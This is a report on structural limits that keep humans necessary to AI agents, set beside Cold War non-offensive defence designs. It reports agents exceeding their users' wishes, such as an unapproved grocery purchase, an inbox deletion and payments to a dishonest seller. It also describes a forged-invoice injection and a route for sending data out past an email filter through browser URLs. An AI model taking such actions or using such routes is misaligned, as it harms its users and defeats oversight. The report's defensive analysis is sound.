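# Structural Limits on AI Systems That Keep Humans Necessary

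## What it means to limit an AI system's reach

Structural limits on AI are features of a system's design that stop it from completing certain tasks without a person, whatever its training or instructions. They matter most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions with tools such as a web browser or an email account. For example, a small firm might want an agent to sort its invoices but not pay them. The firm could connect the agent to its bank account and tell it never to send money. It could also leave the account unconnected, so that the agent can read the invoices and list what is due but has no login, card or key to pay with. The two setups would usually give the same result, but if a forged invoice contains hidden instructions to pay at once, or the model misreads a request, the agent may send the money unless it has no access to the account.

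The instruction is a *behavioural restraint*, a limit that holds only because the system or its owner chooses, or has learned in training, to respect it. The missing connection is a *structural limit*, which comes from how a system is built or what it depends on, and holds whatever the system or its owner intends. *Parallax* (2026), a proposal for the design of agents, similarly calls for properties that hold whatever state the reasoning part of the system is in. Its model is the ordinary computer, where the hardware and operating system stop a program from accessing the core of the machine even if an attacker has taken over the program.

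### Why build a limit in

Consumer products rely heavily on the agent's own restraint. ChatGPT's agent mode asks for permission before it makes a purchase, according to AARP, the American association for older people, and OpenAI has trained it to "actively refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers". An earlier OpenAI agent, Operator, was also supposed to ask first. In February 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to compare prices, and it ordered a grocery delivery costing $31.43, a purchase recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. OpenAI told Fowler, whose column the NZ Herald reprinted, that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. Meta's director of alignment had to scramble to stop an agent from deleting her inbox, according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*. Both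 agents were able to do what their users did not want. Keeping a record afterwards doesn't fix this. Luitel (2026) notes in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that payment tracking doesn't help once an agent has bought something its user never approved.

Restraint has become much better since Operator, at least in the best models. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 models real digital money and 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Three models passed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. The others varied a great deal, even within one company's range. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine times and its sibling Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times. A client who hands over a wallet is therefore relying on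 a property of one particular model, and has to test for it again when the model changes. An enforced check can take some of that weight off the model: Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, replayed human-written attacks on payment agents and found that a few payments reached forbidden recipients when the model was the only safeguard, and none when a fixed check stood between the model and the payment tool. (Uchibeke's company develops the check, and BlockRun, where Chen and colleagues work, operates the gateway through which they ran the 12 models.)

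McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, describes the difference as one between unlikely and impossible. Training makes some outputs less probable but rules none of them out, and a small probability adds up over many actions. If a safeguard misses a share *p* of actions and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. McCann calculates that with *p* at 1 per cent, that chance is 63 per cent after 100 actions and 99.996 per cent after 1,000. Those figures depend heavily on the independence assumption. The nine-out-of-nine results above suggest that failures cluster, so that a model falls for a given trick nearly always or nearly never. That is better than the formula implies for an owner who happens to have a model that resists the trick, but worse for anyone facing an attacker who can look for one that works.

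McCann's second argument is about checking. By Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, no algorithm can decide, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Never making a payment that the policy forbids is such a property. But an algorithm can easily decide whether a single request, written in a fixed format, names an operation on a permitted list. McCann would therefore let programs compute anything but give them no direct access to the world. They could only issue requests, which one gate would carry out or refuse.

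The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, so it doesn't show that any particular agent will misbehave, and McCann grants that sufficiently restricted languages escape it. A gate also can't determine whether a payment is a good one. McCann acknowledges that a structurally governed system with a bad policy will carry out that policy faithfully. The argument does support the more modest claim that a permitted list is far easier to check than a disposition.

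Limiting an AI system's reach appeals to anyone who cannot be sure of its intentions, mostly because the limits can be checked. People can find out whether a system has the credentials for a bank account, even though nobody can yet inspect a trained model and predict how it will act in a situation that no tester thought of.

Similarly, a company that doubts a competitor's promises, or a government that doubts another government's, would rather know what the other side's systems can do. In the invoice example, the missing bank connection binds the model completely, but it binds the firm's owner only until she decides to connect the account, which might take her ten minutes. A limit she can lift that quickly gives a worried rival little more assurance than her promise would. It would give more if lifting it required something she could not easily get, such as a key held by someone else or a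 machine that nobody has built yet.

### Scope, action horizon and physical presence

*Reach* is what an AI system can bring about without a person. It has three dimensions, and a designer can shorten any of them.

Scope is the range of tasks open to the system. A phone app that can only translate menus into English has a narrow scope. Doubao, a voice assistant that comes with some smartphones in China, has a wide one. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), it can complete tasks across any app on the device with the user's permission. For agents that handle money, *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, finds that older and newer designs are converging on giving an agent permission for a narrow task rather than standing authority over a wallet or account.

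An agent's scope depends on what its tools can do in combination, so counting them is a poor way to measure it. McCann describes an agent that can query a database, send email and browse the web, with a filter that checks outgoing email for confidential data. The agent can still send the data out by writing it into a web address and opening that address in the browser. Similarly, an agent with no payment tool can still pay for things if it has a browser and a shopping account with a saved card.

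The action horizon is how long, or for how many steps, a system may act before a person must renew its permission. A travel assistant might search for flights for ten minutes and then stop until its user taps a button. *SARC* (2026), a framework for specifying agents, requires the designer to declare in advance the longest sequence of actions an agent may take before a forced stop, the tools it may use, and the conditions under which control must pass to a human operator.

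Physical presence concerns actions that require someone to be in a particular place. Software may detect a gas leak in a block of flats and work out which valve to close, but if the valve turns only by hand, someone has to go to the cellar to close it.

An AI system's reach is separate from its capability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a long analysis of how AI could lead to catastrophe, treats autonomy as a property of the whole deployment, including the software, tools and permissions around a model. A very capable model can recommend an action without having the authority to carry it out, while a mediocre one connected to an important system can do a great deal of damage. The paper also describes two problems with relying on limited reach. Operators widen a system's access because doing so is useful or convenient, so reach can grow without any escape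 or attack. And a system that produces only text can still have large effects if people act on it. Human approval can also be a weak limit. A clerk who approves every payment an agent proposes, without reading the list, adds a step to the process but very little else. A signature doesn't show whether a person has a real part in a task, so that has to be tested.

### What agents can do in late 2026

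A few years ago there was little reason to design for human involvement, since most tasks failed without it. That has changed fastest in work done on a computer. OpenAI advertises its GPT-6 Astra model for filling in online forms, updating customer records, conducting research, analysing scientific data, building websites, and installing and testing software. The Stanford brief reports that companies already run agents in IT support, procurement and contract drafting, and that FedEx is building what amounts to a workforce of agents across its logistics network. In software, agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the best-known attempt to measure this, but since May it has carried a notice that its figures become unreliable for tasks that would take a person more than 16 hours.

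The pace has surprised people whose job is to forecast it. In early March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January predictions about software engineering already looked much too conservative. By November METR, the evaluation organisation where she works, had a longer and harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

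Agents still do some jobs badly. When METR had models design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI has been testing models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October the best two scored 65 per cent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). A month later Epoch tried six models, including the two that top its general index of capability, and none met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

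People remain necessary in some places because the systems are not good enough. This is not a limit in the sense used above, since nobody designed it and the developers are working hard to remove it. In an earlier attempt at Epoch, in February, AI failed every task. By October it earned two-thirds of the marks. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the October attempt used a wider set of tasks and gave partial credit, but they suggest clear improvement. In a growing range of office and software work, a person takes part because somebody decided that a person should. Keeping that person involved requires time and wages, and somebody else can decide differently.

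### A precedent from military planning

Uncertainty about intentions was a problem for armies long before it was one for software. A state that cannot be sure what its neighbour wants faces the *security dilemma*, in which the measures it takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they arm too. *Common Security and Non-Offensive Defence as Guidelines for Defence Planning* (Møller, 1996), drawing on work by John Herz in 1950 and Robert Jervis in the 1970s, describes several ways this can happen. Each side may buy weapons out of fear of the other's, which produces an arms race. One side may attack early because it expects worse odds later or thinks the other is about to strike. Or each may court allies to keep the other from getting them, which drives the remaining states into the opposing camp. Each round leaves both sides less secure, and this can happen even if neither wanted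 a war.

During the Cold War, European peace researchers developed a proposal called non-offensive defence, under which a country's armed forces would be strong enough to repel an invasion but have little or no ability to carry one out. The proposal was also called "structural inability to attack". Its supporters hoped that neighbours who could see that the country was unable to attack would no longer have to guess whether it intended to.

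Applying this argument about armies to AI is an inference, and nobody seems to have worked the comparison through in print, though the resemblance to an agent with no means of payment is easy to see. The comparison could fail in several ways. An armoured division takes years to raise and is hard to hide, whereas a company may be able to restore a software permission in minutes and leave no trace that outsiders could find. A tank also has no dispositions of its own, while an AI system's conduct is in doubt as well as its owner's. Restraint may also benefit a company less than it benefits a state. Møller argues that a state which gives up expensive long-range forces can spend the savings on a stronger defence, and so become safer. A company that limits its agents' reach mostly gets slower agents, and its competitors may not do the same.

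Three questions therefore decide how much structural limits on AI can do:

- Do the limits keep people indispensable? A person is indispensable to a task if their refusal to take part stops it and no substitute is available in time. A limit can slow a system down, or add a ceremony to its work, without achieving that.
- Do they last under competition? The owner who accepts a limit usually bears the cost of it, and the pressure to remove it grows as the systems improve and as rivals do without.
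- Can others check them? A limit reassures a customer, a regulator or a foreign government only if they have some way of finding out that it is really there, and that it will still be there next month.

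## Non-offensive defence: forces built to defend but not to attack

Non-offensive defence took shape in West Germany in the 1970s, in response to a military problem that seemed to have no solution. Horst Afheldt, who worked at a Max Planck institute near Munich, argued in *Political Conclusions of the Study 'The Consequences of War'* (1973) that conventional weapons could not defend the country and that using nuclear weapons to defend it would destroy it. That left only deterrence, which he thought contradicted itself. Bjørn Møller, who coined the term "non-offensive defence", credits Afheldt more than anyone else with inventing the idea.

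Afheldt's solution, in *Verteidigung und Frieden* (1976) ("Defence and Peace"), began from the theory of nuclear deterrence, which holds that two nuclear powers are safest when neither can destroy the other's missiles in a surprise attack. A government whose missiles would survive has no need to fire them early, and its rival gains nothing by trying to hit them first. Afheldt wanted tanks and infantry to meet the same standard. As Møller explains in *Common Security and Non-Offensive Defence as Guidelines for Defence Planning*, this produced two rules. A country's forces should pose no threat to a neighbour, so that the neighbour has no motive to strike first. They should also offer no target worth striking, which meant scattering them across the country in very small units.

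The aim was *crisis stability*, the absence of any advantage in striking first when war seems near. Dietrich Fischer of New York University, interviewed in *Nonprovocative Defence* (Spencer and Johansen, 1985), gave Egypt in the 1960s as an example of what happens without it. President Nasser built up a bomber fleet to match Israel's. Both fleets stood on open desert airfields, where whichever side attacked first could destroy the other's planes on the ground. When war looked imminent, Israel attacked first, so the bombers had made Egypt less safe. Fischer said that Sweden and Switzerland bought no long-range bombers at the start of the Second World War for fear of giving Hitler a reason to attack.

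In 1982 an international commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme gave this thinking a political name, common security. It answered the security dilemma by arguing that "security can be attained only by common action". On Møller's reading, a government need not care about its rival's welfare, but it had better think at least two steps ahead.

Meanwhile, NATO was moving the other way. West Germany was too narrow for the alliance to gain time by retreating. *After Conventional Cuts* (Conetta and Knight, 1990) describes how the US Army's 1982 AirLand Battle doctrine dealt with this by planning early counterattacks into the flanks and rear of an invading army. A companion plan, Follow-on Forces Attack, added long-range strikes meant to hit the second wave of troops from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, while they were still in their bases. Critics in West Germany concluded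 that NATO would have to launch these strikes before a war began or at its very outset, according to *A Confidence-Building Defense for NATO* (Mengelkamp, Graef and Kühn, 2022). *The Non-Offensive Defense of Europe*, a Science for Peace commentary from the late 1980s, warned of a "hair-trigger situation" in which NATO might strike first after misreading a signal.

Even preparing for defence could be dangerous. Conetta and Knight point out that in a crisis, NATO's commanders would want to move mechanised battalions 50 kilometres or more towards the border. Political leaders could hold the battalions back and risk being unprepared, or let them move and look as if they were about to invade. The Warsaw Pact had far more tanks, and its forces looked even more aggressive to NATO.

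### What counts as being unable to attack

Knight and Conetta (2021), in *Principles for Building Confidence and Stability into National Defenses and International Security*, give a two-part test that closely follows Afheldt's rules. A country's posture (its whole arrangement of weapons, units, supplies and doctrine) is non-provocative if it provides little or no capacity for large-scale or surprise attacks across a border and presents few valuable, vulnerable targets.

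Advocates disagreed about whether single weapons could pass such a test. Fischer classed land mines, bunkers and short-range anti-tank weapons as defensive, because they cannot go far and do only local damage. Møller insists that there is no such thing as a defensive weapon, since an invader also needs anti-tank and anti-aircraft weapons to protect his columns. Møller's view seems safer for anyone checking a limit, because weapons that look harmless one by one may add up to an invasion force, just as an AI agent's tools may together let it make payments.

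Whether an army counts as non-offensive also depends on its neighbours. Møller notes that Vietnam could invade Cambodia but not China. In Europe a large offensive needed heavy armour, while in other regions much lighter forces could overrun a neighbour, and tanks might get stuck for lack of roads. An inspector therefore can't certify an army as non-offensive without considering which countries it might attack. Non-offensive defence still allows troops to counterattack to drive an invader out, as long as they stop at the border.

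### The designs

Most of the designs were for West Germany, and Møller warns that applying them unchanged to another country produces absurd results. Afheldt's design, *area-covering territorial defence*, would have spread small infantry teams with advanced weapons across the whole country. This army could not invade anyone because soldiers without armoured vehicles are too vulnerable to advance across open country under modern fire.

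An attacker can mass his forces at one point while the defenders are spread thin. Anders Boserup, a professor of sociology in Copenhagen, thought accurate missiles with a range of about 100 kilometres could solve this problem. He told Spencer and Johansen that the teams would stay where they were and concentrate only their fire. The missiles could reach targets across the border, but no armoured force could follow them in. By 1983 Afheldt had added a mobile armoured component to his own scheme, which suggests he had come to doubt that scattered teams alone could stop a breakthrough. Other designers proposed a variant for countries with long borders and few troops, in which fire from strongholds around the capital and other important places would channel an attacker towards the mobile forces.

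The most detailed design was the "spider and web" of the Study Group on Alternative Security Policy (SAS), a European group of soldiers, politicians and scientists under the German social scientist Lutz Unterseher. *The spiderweb defense* (Grin and Unterseher, 1988) describes a version in which the web would have 450 light infantry battalions, about 300,000 West German soldiers. Each small team would hold its own patch of ground from several fortified positions. The spider would have 150 mobile, partly armoured battalions from West Germany and its allies. A belt of sensors and mines 14 kilometres deep would run along the border, and the web would extend another 72 kilometres behind it. The rear half of the web would be twice as dense as the front and would rely mostly on local reservists, who could be in position within a day.

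An invader would lose time and vehicles in the mines, then run into fire from teams that he could not easily find or go round. As he slowed, the mobile units would hit his flanks and squeeze his columns into a bottleneck. The web's soldiers would also run the mobile units' communications, supply most of their information about the enemy, hide them behind obstacles and electronic jamming, and resupply them from scattered, camouflaged depots.

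That dependence is the structural limit, because tanks can drive across a border but the depots, communications and cover would stay behind. Grin and Unterseher conclude that the spider would be "unable to operate outside the web". Other supporters are more cautious. Møller, a member of SAS, describes the mobile units as "virtually immobilized" beyond the web, and Conetta and Knight write that their offensive potential "quickly diminishes" there. The cautious version is more believable, because on the SAS figures, forces in West Germany would still have had 2,350 tanks. A government that wanted to use them abroad would mainly have needed supply columns and communications, which take less time to build than a new army.

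SAS calculated that its force would defeat any likely attack within 35 to 45 kilometres of the border. Conetta and Knight favour the design but say that fully supporting this claim would take many field trials and simulations. They cite one computer simulation in which SAS-style infantry, without mobile units, wore down three Soviet motor rifle regiments in a row before these had advanced 80 kilometres. A mobile regiment with artillery support but no web did so before they had advanced 20 kilometres. Neither result tests the web and the spider together, as the design intends. The second also counts slightly against the design, because it suggests that the spider can fight well without a web, at least on home ground.

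A barrier defence places fortifications, fixed obstacles and automated fire at the border, and fortifications can't advance. Møller counts this posture as strictly defensive, even if it includes long-range missiles or aircraft, as long as the country has no mobile land forces that could take and hold ground. By this standard, being unable to invade is enough. A neighbour within range of those missiles might still want to destroy them before they can be fired, which is the danger that motivates Afheldt's second rule.

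Albrecht von Müller, a West German researcher, proposed a zone of mines, drones and long-range fire reaching up to 50 kilometres into East Germany, then 25 kilometres of light infantry, with NATO's heavy armour behind. The armour would have been more dispersed than before but almost as numerous. Conetta and Knight object that such a thin defensive layer in front of it would do little to reassure anyone who feared an invasion.

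The "missing link" approach starts from an ordinary army and leaves out something that an invasion needs. Møller's candidates include mobile air defence and river-crossing equipment. An army that cannot bridge a river can still defend its own bank. Boserup's mix of missiles and unarmoured infantry likewise leaves out armour. The missing-link approach is probably the least disruptive design, since most of the army stays as it is. That also makes it one of the easiest to undo, as a single purchase may restore the ability to attack. Leaving a part out may also weaken the defence, and Møller says only that it would "presumably" not do so critically.

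A tank-free zone lets a country keep its tanks but moves them back from the border, where infantry with anti-tank weapons take over. The country can still attack, but not by surprise, because tanks entering the zone warn the other side and give it time to mobilise. Lowering readiness also gives the other side time. A country might keep only the core staff of a unit and fill the other posts with reservists when needed. Or it might store munitions apart from weapons, weapons apart from the vehicles or aircraft that carry them, or equipment apart from troops. Someone then has to bring these together before the army can move.

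Both measures can backfire in a crisis. A government that fears an invasion will want to move its tanks back to the border and put the shells back in its guns, which may look to the neighbour like the start of an attack. Møller suggests that crisis stability may require the opposite arrangement, with attack-capable units fully ready and close to their fighting positions while the plainly defensive ones stand down in the rear. That would give up most of the warning that the zone provides.

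### Mutual defensive superiority

It is natural to think that two rivals are safest when their forces are equal. Boserup and Møller both rejected this. What matters, they argued, is that each side's defence is stronger than the other side's attack, a condition known as *mutual defensive superiority*. With *D* for defensive strength and *O* for offensive strength, it requires two things of states A and B:

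*D*(A) > *O*(B) and *D*(B) > *O*(A)

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the condition works.

| Forces | A: attack / defence | B: attack / defence | Would A's attack succeed? | Would B's attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, built to attack | 120 / 100 | 120 / 100 | Yes | Yes |
| The same, cut by half | 60 / 50 | 60 / 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Equal, built to defend | 60 / 110 | 60 / 110 | No | No |
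| Only A rebuilt | 60 / 110 | 120 / 100 | No | Yes |
| Unequal, built to defend | 90 / 200 | 40 / 100 | No | No |

If each side has an attack strength of 120 and a defence strength of 100, whichever attacks first wins. Both governments then have a strong reason to go first in a crisis, even though their forces are equal, and halving all the forces doesn't change that. Four scientists made this point to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in an October 1987 letter, which the Federation of American Scientists (1988) published. They were Boserup, von Müller, the Cambridge economist Robert Neild and the American physicist Frank von Hippel. They wrote that reductions would preserve the forces' offensive structure if the composition stayed the same. They proposed cutting tanks, strike aircraft, armed helicopters and long-range artillery to equal levels, well below what the weaker side then had,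 while keeping the forces that could only defend. In *Confining the military to defense as a route to disarmament*, von Hippel recalls that he had met the other three through Pugwash, an international scientists' organisation, where they led a working group on the subject.

If both sides rebuild, so that each side's attack falls to 60 and its defence rises to 110, neither can win by attacking. If only A rebuilds, B no longer has anything to fear from A, which removes one motive for war, but B's attack of 120 can beat A's defence of 110. Fischer told Spencer and Johansen that either side could make the change independently and "without risk". With these numbers, that is true only if A's defence rises above 120. Boserup acknowledged that rebuilding alone demands much more of the defender than a joint change.

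States of different sizes can also satisfy the condition. In the last row, A has about twice B's strength, yet neither could attack successfully. But the margin is thin, and nobody can measure a neighbour's army exactly. If A's attack is an eighth stronger than B estimates, it exceeds B's defence. In the equal pair built to defend, a government would still be safe if its rival's attack were 108 instead of the estimated 60. The condition can reassure both sides only if it holds under each side's own pessimistic estimate.

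Non-offensive defence is difficult for large countries, as Møller concedes. They need long-range mobility just to cover their own territory, and that mobility gives them some ability to invade small neighbours. A web would help by making Russian forces, for example, more mobile in Russia than in Estonia, but it wouldn't solve the problem, so small states need allies. Those allies need long-range forces to come to their aid, and non-offensive defence tries to do without such forces.

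Møller's answer is to divide the means of attack among several states. One might contribute tanks to a joint force, another fighter-bombers, and a third transport and supplies. Together they could liberate an occupied country, but none of them could invade one alone. Mengelkamp and colleagues propose a looser division for NATO's eastern members. Lithuania, for instance, would provide the web, while Germany would store supplies there and send the spider in a crisis. However, their plan needs airlift and rapid redeployment over long distances, which are among the abilities Møller's defenders save money by not buying. Neighbours would have to trust that the spider will stay in the web because it is too small and poorly supplied to leave.

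### Why a defender might manage with less

In the table's equal pair, each side gives up 60 points of attack and gains only 10 of defence, which is enough because both do it. A country in greater danger would need to gain more defence for each point of attack it gave up. Advocates believed this was possible because, as Clausewitz wrote in *On War* (1832), defence is inherently the stronger form of combat. Møller adds that an army has to specialise in defence to get the full benefit.

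Their best-known evidence is the three-to-one rule of thumb, that a prepared defender can stop a breakthrough with a third of the attacker's strength. Møller says that few dispute the rule but many dispute where it applies. It covers single engagements, not whole campaigns or wars, and it fails when the attacker achieves surprise. Suppose a defender spreads 100 battalions evenly over ten sectors, and an attacker sends all 60 of his at one of them. The defender has the larger army, but in that sector the attacker outnumbers him six to one. The defender needs early warning or a way to hold on until help arrives, which is why the designs rely so heavily on sensors, obstacles and delay.

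Other advantages come from fighting at home. Defenders can stock fuel and ammunition in advance, fortify their positions and train on the ground where they will fight. They can usually count on the population's support. They can also let local commanders decide more for themselves, so that losing a headquarters does less damage. But Møller himself points out that once an invader has taken territory and dug in, some of these advantages pass to him, and the defenders have to attack to retake the territory.

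Advocates also expected technology to help. Fischer cited the Falklands War, in which an Argentine Exocet missile costing $250,000 hit a British ship that he believed had cost $50 million, 200 times as much. That comparison leaves out the cost of the missiles that missed and of the aircraft that carried them. Møller thought that small electronic weapons would gradually make tanks, combat aircraft and large warships poorer value for money, though he thought it too early to write them off.

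### Possible counterparts in AI

The comparison in the table below is original to this report, and the AI limits in it are inferred from how the military designs work. The match is weakest on *reversal time*, the time an owner needs to remove a limit and regain the ability it ruled out. Moving even existing tanks back to a border takes long enough for a neighbour to notice, but restoring a software permission may not.

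| Military design | What prevents or delays an attack | Possible AI counterpart | Where the comparison may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area-covering territorial defence | Small, static units without armour | Many narrow systems, each tied to one task | Software can link narrow systems together far more easily than infantry can become an armoured division |
| Spider and web | Mobile units need the home network for supplies and information | A capable agent that works only with one organisation's tools and data | Someone may copy the model and rebuild its surroundings elsewhere |
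| Barrier | Fixed defences cannot take ground | A system that can only block incoming cyberattacks | A model that recognises attacks may also be able to help with them |
| Missing link | The army lacks one thing that an invasion needs | An agent without payment credentials, or a machine that needs a person to turn a valve | The owner can supply the missing part, or the agent may find a way round it |
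| Tank-free zone | Tanks entering the zone give warning | Agents kept off critical networks, with an alarm if one connects | The agent may finish before anybody responds to the alarm |
| Lowered readiness | People must bring troops, weapons and munitions together | Permissions that expire, or that a person stores separately and must release for each task | People may release them out of habit, or automate the release |

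## Objections to non-offensive defence

### Telling defence from attack

Non-offensive defence makes sense only if people can tell an army that is able to invade from one that isn't. If Møller is right that no weapon is purely defensive, diplomats can't write a treaty that bans offensive weapons, and inspectors can't certify that a country has given them up.

The World Disarmament Conference, held in Geneva in 1932, aimed to abolish "aggressive" weapons, cut their numbers or hand them to a world police force. Biddle (1989), in *The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness*, describes how the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart proposed to identify them. Entrenched machine guns had made frontal attacks by infantry hopeless on the Western Front. Liddell Hart therefore classed any weapon that could overcome an entrenched machine gun as offensive, which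 meant tanks, heavy artillery and aircraft. He classed anti-tank and anti-aircraft guns as defensive because they protected the machine gun. Some of his contemporaries objected that a defender also needs tanks, to drive out an invader. He answered that if nobody had tanks, no invasion would succeed, so there would be no invader to drive out.

J.F.C. Fuller, another British theorist, rejected the classification, and the conference broke up without a treaty. Its failure doesn't settle the argument, since some accounts blame political quarrels. But the definitions are awkward. Biddle asks whether an armoured, tracked vehicle with a turret and a gun of about 75 millimetres is a tank. If so, the category includes both the T-34, the main Soviet tank of the Second World War, and a later Soviet vehicle that most armies would call an infantry carrier.

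In 1978 the American political scientist Robert Jervis separated two questions that are easy to run together. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. The other is whether a state can tell, by looking at a rival's forces, which of the two they are for. The answers give four cases:

| | Rivals can tell the two kinds of force apart | Rivals cannot tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Defence has the advantage | "Doubly stable": a state can make itself safe and show that it threatens nobody | A state can make itself safe, but its preparations may still alarm others |
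| Attack has the advantage | A peaceful state can show its intentions, but may lose a war by doing so | The most dangerous case: it pays to attack first, and nobody can recognise a peaceful state |

Non-offensive defence aims at Jervis's doubly stable case, so it needs defence to have the advantage over attack and to be distinguishable from it. Jervis cautioned that the balance between attack and defence may be hard to determine. Liddell Hart, for example, argued in the 1930s that defence had become overwhelmingly strong, then played the argument down after the German victories of 1939 to 1941.

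Jack Levy, writing in 1984, thought the idea of an offence-defence balance "too vague and encompassing to be useful", because scholars defined it in contradictory ways. Jonathan Shimshoni added that a weapon that helps soldiers defend a position may help their state attack. A machine gun helps soldiers hold a trench, but it may also let a state hold that trench with a few men and send the rest to invade elsewhere. A defensive campaign can likewise consist largely of local attacks. He concluded that results in war depend mainly on how inventively each side uses what it has, which nobody can measure beforehand.

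Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann tried to answer the complaint about vagueness in 1998. They defined the offence-defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker must spend $300 million to overcome a defence that cost $100 million, the ratio is three and defence has the advantage. In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (2001), Lynn-Jones reported the objection that this definition confuses the balance with power and skill, and neglects how each side's choices affect the other's. He had earlier defended the theory at length and still found many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive, but he advised scholars to stop looking for a single balance and accept that there are several, some global, some regional and some specific to a pair of states.

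That retreat does not refute non-offensive defence, since a planner in Bonn needed to know only how West German defences would fare against a Soviet attack. But if no general law makes defence stronger, advocates have to show that it is stronger in each case, and their evidence for West Germany was thin. Lynn-Jones also notes that several scholars tested versions of the theory against past battles and wars and concluded that it failed.

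Møller and other advocates reply that they never needed to classify weapons as offensive or defensive, since they judge an army by its whole posture. Their strongest support comes from an opponent, General John Galvin, then NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who used nearly the same test. He told a committee of the US House of Representatives in 1988 that the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons was misleading, because defence takes the same abilities as attack. Biddle quotes him as adding that he judged the Soviet army offensive by what it did with its tanks, where it put their supplies, and what its doctrine and exercises revealed, rather than by how many tanks it had.

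The reply works, but it makes an inspector's job harder, because judging a whole posture takes more expertise and access than counting tanks, and honest experts may disagree. The practical answer is probably the one Jonathan Dean gave the same committee. He listed "outreach weapons", including tanks, artillery, armed helicopters and ground-attack aircraft, and wanted to cut them deeply and add infantry, obstacles and mines in their place. A negotiator can use such a list without believing that every item on it is aggressive, as long as an army without those weapons would struggle to invade.

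### Whether the defence would hold

An army that everyone can recognise as defensive must still be able to win. Stephen Flanagan of the Pentagon's National Defense University doubted that it would, as did other critics of designs that relied on scattered infantry. Conetta and Knight answered these critics as a group, in which they included the British defence scholar David Gates. Gates had asked in the title of a paper whether non-offensive defence was "a strategic contradiction", and his later book *Non-Offensive Defence* (1991) follows the idea from 1949 onwards. The critics argued that an invader could get through such a defence by sending fast columns between the infantry teams, blasting a corridor with artillery, or using artillery to pin down the defenders while his own infantry cleared them out.

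Conetta and Knight estimated how much shelling a spider-and-web defence could withstand. They report that Soviet planning tables assume a battalion dug in over 7 square kilometres will lose 3 per cent of its men for every 100 tons of shells. A battalion in the spider-and-web design would spread over 144 square kilometres, about 20 times the area, but they cautiously reduced the loss rate by a factor of only about four, to 0.7 per cent. At that rate, it would take nearly 4,300 tons to inflict losses of 30 per cent on one battalion, the point at which most planners regard a unit as out of action. They thought teams used to fighting independently could take losses of 50 per cent, which would require more than 7,000 tons. Inflicting losses that high along a corridor 12 kilometres wide and 36 deep would use up most of a Soviet army's artillery ammunition.

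They call this a very rough estimate, and it omits weapons such as fuel-air explosives dropped from aircraft. Still, the margin is large enough to make the blasted corridor look like a poor plan. The infantry assault worried them more. A Dutch defence ministry study cited by Flanagan found that infantry with artillery support could badly weaken defences built mainly to stop tanks. Conetta and Knight accept that such an assault might defeat some designs, but argue that it would fail against the spider and web, because the hidden teams could call down fire on the attackers until the mobile units arrived.

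That may well be right, though it was never tested, and it partly supports the critics. The purest designs, with no tanks at all, are the easiest to beat. Each repair adds some mobile armour, which also adds some ability to cross a border. A country that wants a robust defence therefore has to keep some ability to attack.

### Lost land and threatened allies

If the defence fails and the invader takes a province, an army that cannot attack cannot retake it. An invader whose own country is safe from attack can also withdraw there, regroup and try again.

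Advocates of non-offensive defence quote Clausewitz for the claim that defence is the stronger form of war, but he thought a purely passive defence absurd. On Biddle's reading, Clausewitz thought this strength came mostly from the counterattack. An invader loses men to disease, sieges and the guarding of supply lines until he can go no further. The best time to counterattack is then, before he has dug in. Clausewitz was even willing to let a successful counterattack continue past the border.

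Most designs allow for this by keeping mobile units that can counterattack on home ground. The more radical designers left these units out because they expected accurate weapons to inflict ruinous losses on any force advancing towards an enemy, whether it was invading or counterattacking. If they were right, their designs are more open to the objection than the others, because the same weapons would also protect an invader who had settled into a captured province.

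Mobile units that depend on a home network are no use either if the invader overruns the whole network. Conetta (1995), in *Nonoffensive Defense and the Transformation of US Defense Posture*, calls this the "Kuwait scenario", after Iraq's seizure of that country in 1990. His milder remedy is an embargo on the aggressor, with a defensive shield to protect the neighbours meanwhile, though he admits that this might take years. His other remedy resembles Møller's, in which several countries each contribute one part of an invasion force. Conetta would add an international agency that controls some of the communications, supply and transport the parts need to operate far from home. If no neighbour of the occupied country offered a base, the force would also have to seize one with paratroops and amphibious units. Conetta doesn't want any country to own many of these units, because they make long-distance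 invasions possible.

Møller calls the problem "a real dilemma" and thinks pooling solves it. But pooling works by making every contributor indispensable, so any one of them can also stop a rescue by refusing to take part. Pooling will therefore appeal more to countries that fear abuse than to countries that expect to need rescuing.

Conetta has a better answer for allies who are threatened but not yet conquered. Light infantry, anti-tank teams, artillery and air defences can travel a long way and join an ally's own defensive network. They could not take much ground on their own, so their mobility need not frighten anyone. This works only if the ally already has such a network and invites them in early enough.

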